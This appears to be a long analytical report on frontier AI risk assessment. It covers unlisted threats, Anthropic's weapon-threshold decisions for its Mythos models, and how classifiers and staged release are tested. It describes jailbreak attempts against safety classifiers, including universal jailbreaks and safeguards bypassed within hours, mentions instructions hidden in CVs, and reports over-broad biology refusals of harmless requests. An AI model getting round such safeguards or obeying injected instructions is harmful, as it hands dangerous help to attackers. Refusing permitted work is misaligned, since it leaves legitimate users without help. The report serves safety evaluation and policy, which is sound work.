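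A developer can still choose a margin before testing, publish the assumptions behind it and say when it will run out. If it tests a model on 1 December with a fourfold margin in task length, and assumes that horizons double every 3.6 months, it should expect a successor to reach the threshold in early July. If METR then reported a doubling time of three months, the date would move to early June, and outsiders could ask whether the developer had brought its next test forward.

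## Threats that nobody listed

A developer can leave a wide safety margin on every threat it tests and still miss one it never thought of. To conclude that a model is safe to release, the developer also has to assume that its list of threat models includes every serious threat. Suppose it has tested a model for four threats and puts the remaining chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent for each. If there is a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe from a threat not on the list, the total is about 2.4 per cent. Perfect tests of the four listed threats would reduce the total only to 2 per cent.

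A claim about a single weapon has the same weakness, because a threat model is partly a list of routes. In the earlier example, the developer tested production because every route seemed to pass through it. But suppose a person could instead get the finished material from someone who already has it, and the model's help with deception gives them a 15 per cent chance of doing so. Their chance of completing the plan is then 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.25, or about 1.9 per cent, nearly four times the developer's limit of 0.5 per cent. The inability claim would therefore be false even if the model failed every production task.

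### What the rules ask about the list

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using a system as intended, rather than every possible risk (European Commission, *Article 9*, online text as it stood in July 2026). They must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and any others found in monitoring data after the sale.

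The provider of the CV tool should foresee that it might undervalue people who took career breaks. The provider might not foresee that the tool marks down CVs made with a particular editor that many blind applicants use. If monitoring reveals this, the provider has to evaluate the new risk, but it never has to prove that no undiscovered risks remain. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If hundreds of employers bought the same tool, one quirk could shut a person out of a whole trade, and the provider could argue that this was beyond its control.

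Anthropic's 2025 policy was much more demanding, because it required the company to make a compelling case that no untested threat carried a substantial risk. Yet it listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation, without setting a threshold for it, and left out persuasion because the company did not understand it well enough. Anthropic was honest about these gaps, but they make it hard to argue convincingly that nothing important was missing. Sixteen months later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold.

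The 2026 policy dropped the requirement. Anthropic now has to publish its criteria for choosing which threats to assess. In its first Risk Report, in February, Anthropic wrote that it focused on a few especially salient catastrophic risks. The August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this list is not exhaustive. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threat models, even if they are not catastrophic enough on their own. The objection has some force, because the August report itself cites recent cyber incidents inside the company, according to OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

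The European code of practice for general-purpose models, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to assess certain named risks, such as loss of control, and then look for others. They start from five broad types of risk, such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights, and take into account serious incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office. The code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but as part of analysing each risk the signatory has already identified. A developer could therefore follow the code and never test for a danger it had not identified.

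Some developers had not even promised to look for unlisted threats. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company's framework a zero for identifying unknown risks because it mentioned no procedure for staff or outsiders to find new threats before release.

### Declaring the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify every assumption behind their evaluations. For existing models, it identifies three main assumptions and considers them separately for human misuse and for harm by an AI system acting on its own.

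| Assumption | Misuse by people | Harm by an AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The list includes every relevant threat | may be justifiable if evaluators can find every threat that attackers could | much harder, because the AI may notice threats that people do not |
| A model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous one | may be justifiable if evaluators know the field as well as attackers do | unclear how, because the AI may use methods that no human would |
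| Testers drew out enough of the model's ability | may be justifiable if testers have better access than attackers | unclear how, because testers must get close to the model's true limit |

Evaluators can overlook a way to succeed even in a simple test. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a customer-service test in which the model played an airline agent. The airline did not allow changes to its cheapest tickets, so the designers expected the model to refuse a customer who asked to change one. The model instead upgraded the ticket to a class that allowed changes, then changed the flight. The test counted this as a failure. This scoring mistake only made the model look slightly worse at its job, but in a test for a dangerous ability, the same mistake would count a success as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

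Developers also use tests to predict when future models will become dangerous, which requires seven more assumptions. They look for *precursors*, easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. They must assume that they have considered the threats from the next models, that their proxy tasks measure the precursors, that their elicitation is adequate, and that a model can't become dangerous without the precursors. They must also assume that the gap between precursor and danger is wide enough for them to catch the danger in time, that they are tracking everything that improves models, and that their forecasts are accurate.

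Barnett and Thiergart think developers could probably track what goes into their models, but see no robust way to justify assuming a gap between a precursor ability and a dangerous one, because the two might appear together. Forecasters could earn trust through a good record, but they don't have one yet, and there may not be many more generations of models to build it on.

Outside experts would review the justifications, and the developer would withhold any details that might give attackers ideas. If the developer published no list, or if the experts found its justifications inadequate, it would have to stop development and, in some cases, deployment. For high-risk systems, the assumptions must hold with "very high probability". That is a strict test, because a regulator that wants to be 95 per cent confident that ten independent assumptions all hold needs to be about 99.5 per cent confident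 in each.

The proposal's two requirements, publishing the assumptions and justifying them, have very different consequences. Publishing them would be a small burden and would give outsiders something specific to dispute. In the weapon example, the developer would have to write that every route to the weapon involves producing the material, and a critic could reply that a person might obtain it already made. But Barnett and Thiergart also hold that many of the assumptions can't be justified at present, so a regulator that required justification now would halt a good deal of frontier development. They would accept that result. Someone who thinks a halt would do too much harm can still support publishing the assumptions.

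*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests a more flexible standard. Assessors would also ask which assumptions a claim depends on, but the evidence they required would depend on how severe an error could be, whether it could be reversed, and what the alternatives were. This suits the CV tool well. For a biological weapon, an error would be severe and irreversible, so assessors would need very strong evidence, and the flexible standard may be nearly as demanding as the strict one.

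### Ways of finding what is missing

Engineers in other industries have methods for finding hazards that nobody has listed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them and warns that methods designed for systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour can work less well on frontier AI, which is complex and has no single purpose.

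In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each feature of a system. In a chemical plant, "more pressure" prompts the team to ask what could raise the pressure and what would happen next. For an AI agent, "more copies" might prompt the team to ask what 10,000 agents could do together. But the method is designed to find departures from the way a system is supposed to work, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use.

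In failure mode and effects analysis, a team breaks a system into parts and works out how each could fail. This is less useful for a neural network, whose parts have no specified jobs, and it can miss harm that occurs without any malfunction, such as when a model gives an attacker accurate instructions. The team can also work backwards from a harmful outcome to its possible causes. This may reveal causes that the part-by-part analysis missed, but somebody must think of the outcome first. Published catalogues of AI risks help with that, although a long catalogue can seem complete when it is not.

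Open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of dangers, can reveal behaviour that no analyst predicted. The testers still have to recognise it as dangerous, and a chemist might recognise a dangerous answer that a software engineer would ignore. Outside experts widen the search, but each mostly knows one field, so a panel of biologists and a panel of fraud investigators could both miss a threat that combines biology with fraud.

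Incident reports describe events that have already happened, so they don't depend on anyone having imagined the threat. Ziosi and colleagues note that many incident databases rely on voluntary reports and may over-represent events that attracted publicity. The databases also can't include a new kind of incident until it has happened once. The OECD entry on Anthropic has an AI-written summary of a press article about the company's own report, so it could include only what the company chose to disclose.

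These methods fail in different ways, so a developer that uses several will find more threats than a developer that uses only one. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many developers' frameworks concentrate on what models can do and tend to do, with less systematic coverage of where people use the models and which tools they connect to them. A developer that builds its list from abilities alone is therefore likely to miss threats that come from a new tool or a new kind of customer.

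### Estimating how much is missing

The Good-Turing rule, mentioned earlier as a way to estimate the chance of a new kind of failure, seems to offer a way to check a list of threats for gaps. Suppose a developer has 200 reports of harmful behaviour by its model and sorts them into 30 kinds, 14 of which appear exactly once. Under the rule, the estimated chance that the next report will be of a new kind is 14/200, or 7 per cent.

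This is because, if we removed each of the 200 reports in turn and compared it with the other 199, only the 14 whose kind appears once would be new. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) derives a limit on the rule's typical error. For 200 independent reports, that limit is about 5.6 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 2 or 12 per cent.

The rule works well for ordinary failures. Li and colleagues tested their version of the rule on coding sessions in which a judge model had found 538 kinds of failure. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to be 95 per cent confident that the next session had less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing a new kind. That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, but a developer could do it.

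The estimate is much less informative about catastrophic threats, because it measures how often new kinds of failure occur, not how bad they are. A harm that occurs once in a million sessions adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the chance of a new kind of failure, but if customers run 10 million sessions a month, it will happen about ten times in that month.

The rule also assumes the reports are independent samples of what will happen after release. If testers work in pairs from the same script and each pair reports every failure twice, no kind of failure will appear exactly once, so the estimate will be zero. If testers try a type of task half as often as customers do, Li and colleagues can correct for this by counting each new failure on that type of task twice. But weighting can't correct for a use that testers never tried, and a developer doesn't know how often people will attempt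 to build weapons, or by what methods.

Comparing lists from two groups of experts may work better, because a list of threat models is not a sample of events. Suppose one panel lists 20 threats and another, working separately, lists 15, with 10 in common. The second panel found half of the first panel's threats. If it also found half of all threats, there are 30 in total. The two panels listed 25 between them, so about five are on neither list.

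This calculation, which ecologists use to count animals, requires the panels to be independent. Experts who have read the same papers tend to think of the same threats and overlook the same ones. If the two lists shared 14 threats instead of 10, the estimated total would be 21.4, and the combined list of 21 would look almost complete. A high estimate of missing threats is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a low estimate is only weak evidence that the list is complete.

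### Releasing in stages and watching

Defenders of releasing models after testing them against an incomplete list of threats can argue that every safety-critical field does something similar. A drug trial in which none of 3,000 volunteers suffers a certain side effect rules out only rates above about one in 1,000. Regulators approve the drug anyway, and doctors report rarer effects later. An AI developer can likewise release a model to a few users, watch what happens and expand access gradually. The European code gives staged access as an example of a safety measure, and suggests monitoring through user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, and searches of public forums for signs of misuse.

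Suppose an unlisted harm affects one user in 10,000. A developer that releases its model to 1,000 people has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. If it then expands to 100,000 people, it should expect about ten cases, and can stop before it reaches 10 million users and 1,000 cases. Staged release works very well if each case is a deleted database, but not if each case is an epidemic, because the first one is already a disaster.

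Monitoring has to catch attackers before they cause irreversible harm. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of detection, and 1 per cent of undetected attempts succeed. The developer will catch a persistent attacker before they succeed about 84 per cent of the time. If there are five such attackers, the developer will catch all of them in time about 42 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the monitoring was designed to detect the threat. If the chance of detection falls to 1 per cent because nobody has listed the threat, the developer will catch a single attacker only about half the time.

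Monitoring finds new kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents the most notable and novel cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including biological misuse. The report can't include attempts the company missed, so it doesn't show what share of attempts monitoring catches.

Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic left its biological-weapons classifiers off for those chats for eleven months, from May 2025 until April 2026. The company had already listed this threat and built defences against it. The gap is not evidence that anybody misused the chats.

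The comparison with other fields is weaker in two more ways. Restricting early access to vetted users excludes most of the people who might misuse a model, so a first stage with little misuse is weak evidence that the next will be the same. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that safety measures in established industries have a long operating record, whereas many of those for frontier AI are new. Staged release therefore works well for harms that start small, leave visible signs and stop when the developer withdraws the model, but poorly for a biological weapon or a model whose weights are already public.

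Nuclear engineers can't list every possible cause of an accident, so they add barriers that don't depend on knowing the cause. A containment building, for example, is meant to hold in radioactive material however the leak started. An AI developer can similarly keep a model's weights on its own servers and limit the tools the model can use. These barriers may stop a threat that nobody foresaw, but nobody can test them against it in advance.

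## What developers do when a capability cannot be ruled out

When tests leave open whether a model could help someone make a weapon, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have released several such models with extra safeguards, without establishing that the models had crossed the threshold at which those safeguards are required.

### Safeguards without a finding

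Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), the security measures and filters that its policy required for models past the CBRN-3 threshold, although it had not found that Opus 4 was past that threshold. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports uplift trials, expert red-teaming and several sets of virology tasks. In the main uplift trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 per cent, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent.

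That is two and a half times the score, but building a weapon takes much more than a good written plan. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the level of help that ASL-3 guards against. Under the default rule in its 2025 policy, this was enough to require the ASL-3 safeguards.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs software for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as "High" in biology as a precaution. In August it did the same with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

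Outsiders cannot tell from a precautionary "High" label whether a model is dangerous, or whether it is harmless and the tests were too weak to show it.

### Judgements about AI research

Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold for automated AI research, which a model reached once it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The company then had to write a case that identified the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but repeated a warning from its report on Opus 4.5 that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

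Much of Anthropic's evidence was the opinion of its own staff. It surveyed 16 employees about Opus 4.6, and none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. These employees know the job well, but the sample was small and they were judging their own company's model.

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The company therefore did much of what crossing the threshold would have required, while maintaining that the model had not crossed it. This was a good response to a doubtful conclusion, because readers who disagreed with the conclusion could still examine the argument about the risk.

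### Mythos 5 and novel weapons

By June 2026, Anthropic routinely treated its strongest models as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, a threshold it now calls CB-1. Deciding about novel weapons was harder. A model reaches the threshold for these, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists. The scarcity of these specialists is now the main obstacle to making such weapons. Anthropic had revised the CB-2 threshold in late May, shortly before it released the model that came closest to it.

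That model is available to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5 and to everyone else, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. The strongest evidence that it had reached CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average.

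This looks very much like a model replacing rare expertise, but six teams are too few to be sure. If generalist and specialist teams using the model were equally good, generalist teams would still take the top two places one time in five. No team did the task without the model, so the time saved is only an estimate.

In another trial, closer to the real threat, five teams worked on a catastrophic biological scenario. Each had a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high help with most steps, but graders found critical gaps in all five plans. By the formula for a clean result, five failures in five attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 45 per cent. In a chemical trial, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. The model gave significant help, but the comparison group was too small to measure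 precisely how much.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, mainly because of two weaknesses. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced an idea that reviewers considered new. It also had poor judgement. For example, it carried out plans after noticing flaws in them, and offered optimistic timelines that it withdrew when challenged. Anthropic could not check whether any of the model's biological designs would work. Anthropic added that AI tends to do worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best science out of a model takes a lot of expertise.

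The model's lack of new ideas seems the better reason, because original ideas are a large part of what a world-leading specialist offers. Its need for expert users is less reassuring, because CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which could supply its own scientists and correct some of the model's bad judgement.

Anthropic called the decision "much less clear and obvious" than earlier ones. It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, and would probably improve an expert team's chances of making a new weapon. It therefore added classifiers to Fable 5 that block advanced biology, and began offering vetted users those abilities through Mythos 5. It conceded that a determined and well-resourced state might have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic judged the overall risk from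 novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model.

### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next version in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes a second run of the rice exercise, with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. The ranking of specialists and generalists changed between June and September, as one would expect if the model had removed most of the difference between them and what remained was due to chance.

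Experts in weapons defence also rated how much the model helped them develop a catastrophic scenario, on a scale from 0 to 4. A 3 means help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a 4 means rare insights that few people in the world could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but a third gave it 0. If the first two ratings were 3, the chemists' median is 3 and their average is 2, so the model seems more or less helpful depending on which figure the developer reports. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

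Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to try to design a dangerous agent with the model's help. The model contributed a lot, but the finished plans were only marginally feasible, and the fellows needed their own knowledge to ask useful questions.

The verdict was based on the two weaknesses from June and two more. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented a citation but sometimes misrepresented what a real paper had found, and it drew up laboratory plans that ignored limits such as a small staff. Better prompting and tools reduced these problems somewhat, but did not reduce the shortage of new ideas.

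The red-teamers mostly used an earlier version of the model without safety training, which Anthropic suspects had worse weaknesses than the finished model. They may therefore have underestimated the model that customers received. Anthropic saw similar faults in the finished version, and said that the difference between the two modestly reduced its confidence. Biologists who had tried both Mythos 5 and 5.1 rated 5.1 the same or lower, even though it did slightly better across the tests overall. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on LessWrong, assumes that the newer model is more dangerous anyway, which is the safer assumption when the evidence conflicts.

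### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2. But they objected that the verdict depended too heavily on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. They also noted that Anthropic had added no new automated tests for CB-2 since May, although expert panels may become too slow as models improve faster.

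The reviewers also objected to how Anthropic elicited the model's abilities in one test. The model receives RNA sequences with a measured score for each, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones that should score highly. Anthropic compares its results with those of 57 skilled people, who had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The reviewers estimated that people had between two and ten times the model's resources, and asked Anthropic to raise the token limit or show how the score changes with it.

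Anthropic's own results give this objection some support. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it a larger budget of 24 hours and two million tokens, along with eight reports on earlier attempts. But the reports may have helped more than the larger budget did, so an experiment that changed only the budget would be a better test.

The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of its conclusion about chemical and biological weapons, although outsiders had graded some of the exercises. For research automation, Anthropic had let METR test the model and reach its own view. The reviewers wanted someone with access to the unpublished data to do the same for weapons. This is their best suggestion, because the conclusion depends mainly on how one weighs a few experts' opinions, and the company selling the model should not be the only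 one to weigh them.

### Mythos 5.2 and the missing number

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version in November. Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2, after two new exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. No report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders thought that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in the virus exercise and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth exercise said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

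The 15 days cannot be compared with the 72.5 days in June, because the tasks were different. Teams also reported problems with the software around the model, which may have lowered their scores.

Mowshowitz accepts the verdict but asks what score would have changed it, and doubts that this method will detect the model that finally crosses the threshold. The complaint is fair, because a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is much more reassuring if the developer stated beforehand that, say, a 6 would count as crossing the threshold.

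### When models reach the top of the tests

Anthropic also runs automated tests related to known weapons and, for each test, sets the score at which it considers a result notable. The table compares two models' scores with those thresholds.

| Test | Notable level | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
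| Virology questions with images | 0.221 (experts' average) | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | 10 of 10 pathogens | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

On the questions with images, both models score more than twice the experts' average, so a higher score from the next model would be weak evidence that it had become more dangerous. On the first virology task, Mythos 5 did worse than two older models because it gave shorter answers that left out small steps the marking scheme rewarded. Anthropic was right not to treat this as a sign of less ability, since a user could ask for the missing steps.

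The DNA test is the only one of the four on which both models score far below the notable level, and Anthropic plans to stop using it. Its grading can reject a valid design and accept one that would not produce a working virus, so a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Dropping the test has little effect on the assessment of known weapons, because Anthropic already treats these models as past that threshold.

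Tests of AI research have lost their value even faster. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of the automated tasks, so Anthropic did not run the tasks on Mythos 5.1. Instead, it relied on its staff's experience that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, and on internal measures that showed no sustained doubling in the speed of progress. Anthropic says it was less confident about this threshold in its August Risk Report than in earlier reports, partly because the tests were no longer useful and partly because of early signs that progress was speeding up. *Section 1*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, records that Anthropic was already less sure about that model in April than about any earlier one.

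Mowshowitz rejects the equivalent verdict on Mythos 5.2 because METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times. That is just below Anthropic's threshold of a doubling, but the estimate's range extends to three times. A developer that must rule out crossing the threshold, as Anthropic had to under its 2025 policy, cannot do so with that range.

A high score doesn't always show that a model has a capability. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to doubt that the model could manipulate real people, but they don't rule it out.

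### The lean toward "not crossed"

Because developers rely on proxy tasks, every test for a novel weapon covers only part of the process. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this biases developers toward concluding that a model hasn't crossed CB-2. They need evidence about almost the whole process to conclude that it has, but only one missing or uncertain part to conclude that it hasn't. This bias can arise even if everybody involved is honest.

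Suppose a new weapon requires ten abilities, and an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a model has each one. If the abilities are independent, the chance that the model has all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. An assessor who reports the likelier answer will say that the model is below the threshold, even though it probably has each ability. A 35 per cent chance that a model could help make such a weapon would still justify expensive safeguards.

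The bias depends on which conclusion the developer has to prove. Anthropic used both approaches in its report on Mythos 5. For known weapons, it would have classified the model as past the threshold "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". For novel weapons, it listed the weaknesses it considered disqualifying and concluded that the model was below the threshold, CB-2. If it had applied the first approach to novel weapons, it would have had trouble justifying that conclusion, because it had placed the model near the threshold.

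The post proposes keeping the existing thresholds and adding warning levels beneath them. Each level would concern a bottleneck in the process and depend on something a developer can measure, such as how long teams take or how often experts have to correct the model. A developer would commit in advance to the safeguards each level triggers, and if a model reached a level, the developer would have to justify *not* adding its safeguards.

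For example, a developer might promise to restrict advanced biology once graders estimate that a model saves a team 20 working days. Mythos 5 would have triggered the restriction in June, without anyone having to decide whether it matched a world-leading specialist. But Mythos 5.2, a stronger model, would not have triggered it in November, because graders estimated that it saved 15 days on a new task. The developer would therefore have to keep using the same task or adjust the trigger whenever the task changed.

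Anthropic can reply that it added the safeguards anyway. It has said that once the right protections are in place, it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer matters less to the overall risk. It also has a reason not to declare a crossing too readily, since the resulting restrictions would block useful research. The post accepts that overclaiming is a mistake and that Anthropic did add protections, but objects that the company had not been committed to adding them. Another developer could reach the same "not crossed" verdict from the same evidence and release its model with no new safeguards.

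That objection is strong enough to make warning levels worth trying, though people would first have to agree on them. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, warns that dangerous levels of ability are less well defined in biology than in cybersecurity, and that policymakers may be unprepared for the question of what should count as dangerous.

### Showing that safeguards work

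Once a developer assumes that a model has a dangerous capability, it has to show that its safeguards keep the capability from people who would misuse it, instead of showing that the capability is absent. This is easier to test in some ways. The developer can send the protected model thousands of forbidden requests and count how many it answers. The developer can also repair a weak filter after release, but can't easily remove knowledge from a model that people are already using.

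The main safeguard is usually a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. For Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, researchers generated 10,000 attempts to *jailbreak* a model, that is, to get around its safeguards by prompting it in unusual ways. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, and increased the share of ordinary users' requests that the model refused by only 0.38 percentage points.

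Those figures are a property claim about a fixed collection of attacks, and the provider of the CV tool could have analysed them with the same formulas. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt has an independent 4.4 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts have about a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one forbidden answer.

One answer is rarely enough to make a weapon, so Anthropic was more concerned about a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that works on a range of forbidden questions. It invited outsiders to attack a prototype and try to get answers to ten such questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none got detailed answers to all ten. By the formula for a clean result, up to 1.6 per cent of similar people might still succeed. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

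Anthropic then opened a more usable version to the public, with eight levels to pass. Four of 339 participants, or 1.2 per cent, passed all eight, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak. The systems and participants differed between the two tests, so the close match with the earlier bound is partly luck. The result still shows that a low success rate gives little protection when one person can publish a technique for everyone else. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* later offered researchers rewards for finding universal jailbreaks in classifiers the company had built for the ASL-3 standard but not yet released.

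The figures from 2026 are patchier, and the clearest ones are about cybersecurity. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*, a summary from a security news aggregator, reports that a new classifier blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use one known technique, but this is little evidence of how well it would block the next one. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute got past Anthropic's cyber safeguards within hours to days.

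A count of jailbreaks can be misleading, because one that reveals a harmless fact matters far less than one that gives a novice a working cyberattack. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic believes the industry has no consistent way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The company is developing a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a weapon and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft. For Fable 5.1, it reported another clean result, with no evidence of a jailbreak at the most serious level, critical.

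### What false alarms cost

A classifier that protects against a rare danger will mostly stop harmless requests. Suppose a model receives a million biology requests a month, 100 of them dangerous. If the classifier catches 99 per cent of the dangerous requests and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the others, it will stop 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 100 of the requests it stops will be dangerous.

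Anthropic accepted many more false alarms than that when it launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology blocked. A less capable Claude model usually answered biology questions instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad block let people use the model for everything else in the meantime. This was reasonable because Anthropic believed the model could give an attacker help they "could not find anywhere else".

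*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes sessions that the safeguards stopped in the middle of harmless tasks, and quotes a user's joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". In September, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) quoted the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said that customers wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

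By then Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define forbidden biology and retrained the classifier, which diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology requests as a result. If the old classifier had diverted 900,000 of the million requests in the example, the new one would divert 135,000. Axios also reported that some users would see about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions.

A classifier may raise far fewer false alarms because it has become better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, or because it lets more of everything through. Anthropic confirmed that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful material and on research with both harmless and harmful uses. But it gave no figure for how many dangerous requests get through, so outsiders can't tell how much protection it gave up, if any. When safeguards are the main evidence for safety, a developer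 should publish the rates of false alarms and missed dangerous requests together, and update them as attackers find new methods.

Even the improved classifier blocks virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. Anthropic concedes that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology and drug development. The company expects AI to do the most good in these fields, so the precaution also keeps scientists from doing medical research with the model.

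To reduce that burden, Anthropic gives vetted scientists access to Mythos with looser restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company keeps these customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. A dishonest scientist who passed the vetting, or a thief who took over an approved account, would not need a jailbreak to use the restricted capabilities. The company's evidence about its safeguards therefore has to cover the vetting and the monitoring as well as the classifiers.

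## Judging the two bodies of evidence side by side

Suppose the provider of the CV-screening tool built it on the frontier model from the weapon example. An assessor could then receive one file from the provider and another from the model's developer. The files partly cover the same software, but they support different claims, and strong evidence in one cannot fill a gap in the other.

### Two files for one product

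The provider's technical documentation explains how the provider adapted the underlying model and reports the test in which the tool judged 950 of 1,000 applications correctly. The provider also needs instructions for employers, a declaration of conformity and a plan for monitoring the tool after sale.

A developer that has signed the European code of practice sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's systemic risks, including its evaluations, safeguards and safety margins. The developer's own policy may also call for a public system card or risk report. None of these documents might mention hiring. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably kill more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, so a tool that unfairly rejected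 100,000 job applicants would not meet the definition.

The tool's accuracy is no evidence about weapons capability, because all 1,000 test inputs were job applications. A more capable model can also make one claim easier to support and the other harder. A model too weak to follow a paragraph of English would be below every capability threshold, but would sort applicants about as accurately as random guessing. If the provider switches to a stronger model and accuracy rises from 95 to 97 per cent, the provider's claim is easier to support, but the stronger model's developer has more capabilities to rule out.

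Some of the developer's evidence is useful to the provider. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its system card, and about as well on tests of bias. A provider could reasonably expect Opus 5.5 to resist instructions hidden in CVs at least as well as its predecessor. But the provider still has to test how often the finished tool follows such instructions, which a comparison between models does not show, and how it treats nurses who trained abroad, which a general test of bias does not show.

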